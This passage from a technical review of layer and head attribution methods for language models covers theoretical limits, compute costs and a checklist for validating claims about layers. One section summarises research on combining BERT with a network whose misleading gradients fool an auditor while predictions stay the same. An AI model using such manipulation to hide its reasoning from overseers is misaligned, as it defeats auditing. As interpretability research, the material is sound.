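The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it does not prove that a particular score is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

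These results concern input features. To apply the theorem to layers, one can multiply each layer's output by a factor between 0 and 1 and treat the factors as the features. It is not known whether real transformers produce a rich enough set of functions of those factors, so the theorem suggests that layer scores may fail but does not prove it. Arora and colleagues use a similar framing to argue that the theorem does not apply to MAttr because the method is not complete. Adding the same number to all of MAttr's scores changes nothing, so their sum has no meaning. Even if the theorem does not apply, MAttr's scores could still be wrong.

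Bilodeau and colleagues also show what remains possible. The gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, a user can simply run the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the question is whether it changes by at least ε within a distance δ. Their test needs n random evaluations, never raises a false alarm, and detects a real change with a probability of at least

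1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations are enough to detect a change in a single feature about 92% of the time. Ten features together require about 20,000 evaluations. A model has few enough layers that testing them one at a time in this way is practical.

### Changing gradients without changing predictions

A model's predictions also do not determine its gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, combined a fine-tuned BERT with a small network that had very large, misleading gradients. The combined model's predictions matched the original's on 99% of film reviews, but the share of reviews in which the first word had the highest gradient score rose from 8.3% to 99.5%.

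Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. It gave the first word the highest score in 2.2% of reviews before the manipulation and 2.8% after. Its scores depend on the model's output along a whole path of inputs, and the combined model's output was nearly the same along that path. But the figure rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original BERT to have small gradients.

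They scored words, not layers, and were concerned with a developer who wants to hide a model's reasoning from an auditor. Researchers who study their own BERT rarely have to worry about deliberate manipulation, but the experiment still matters to them because it shows that two models can behave almost identically and have completely different gradient explanations. Kim's rescaling of attention heads, which changed gradient norms but no predicted labels, is a milder example within one architecture. Neither manipulation would mislead a researcher who directly compared predictions with and without a component.

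### Using scores to narrow a search

Layer scores can still be useful. If ablation is the final test, gradient scores are only used to choose what to ablate, so some errors are acceptable. Integrated gradients reached a CPR of 1.30, compared with about 0.25 for a random order, which shows that a gradient ranking can contain a good deal of information about the effects of interventions.

Gradient estimates are often worst for whole layers, where they also save the least work because a model has few layers to ablate. But a 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, and gradients can score them all with about as much compute as three forward passes. A researcher could then ablate only the 50 highest-scoring heads.

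That shortlist will miss components whose importance the gradient underestimates. Ablating a random sample of the low-scoring heads helps estimate how many. If none of 60 sampled heads has a large effect, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the low-scoring heads do. The whole search then takes about 114 forward passes per example instead of 1,025.

MAttr also weakens the argument that gradient scores need less compute. In its standard form, it took 500 backward passes per task to rank heads and feed-forward parts, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for integrated gradients with 10 steps and 100 to 1,000 for the simplest gradient score. Gradients keep one clear advantage because they can score a single example, whereas MAttr learns one ranking for a whole dataset.

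### Checking a claim about a layer

A claim that a layer matters to a task is much easier to trust after the following checks:

1. Name the output, the baseline and the normalisation. For two labels, the difference between their logits is usually the safest output. State what replaces a missing activation, and whether the scores are signed, absolute or shares of a total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that scores have meaning only relative to such choices, and cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

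2. Compute the same profile on untrained models with several sets of random weights, and on a copy fine-tuned with shuffled labels. Report how closely each one matches the main result, and use the comparison to rule out explanations, not to rank methods.

3. Repeat the fine-tuning and the scoring with different random seeds. Even a strong method can vary: on one set of science questions, MAttr's CPR for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.99 in the main run but averaged 2.50 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

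4. Bypass the layer on examples that played no part in choosing it, and compare the effect with that of bypassing other layers at similar depths. Remove it together with other likely layers to look for redundancy, and measure an unrelated task to find out whether the damage is general.

5. Keep the claim to what the intervention tested. "In five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, bypassing layer 9 reduced sentiment accuracy more than bypassing any other layer, and had little effect on grammaticality judgements" is a claim that such an experiment can support. "Layer 9 is where BERT understands sentiment" would also need evidence of what the layer reads, what it adds, and how the later layers use it.
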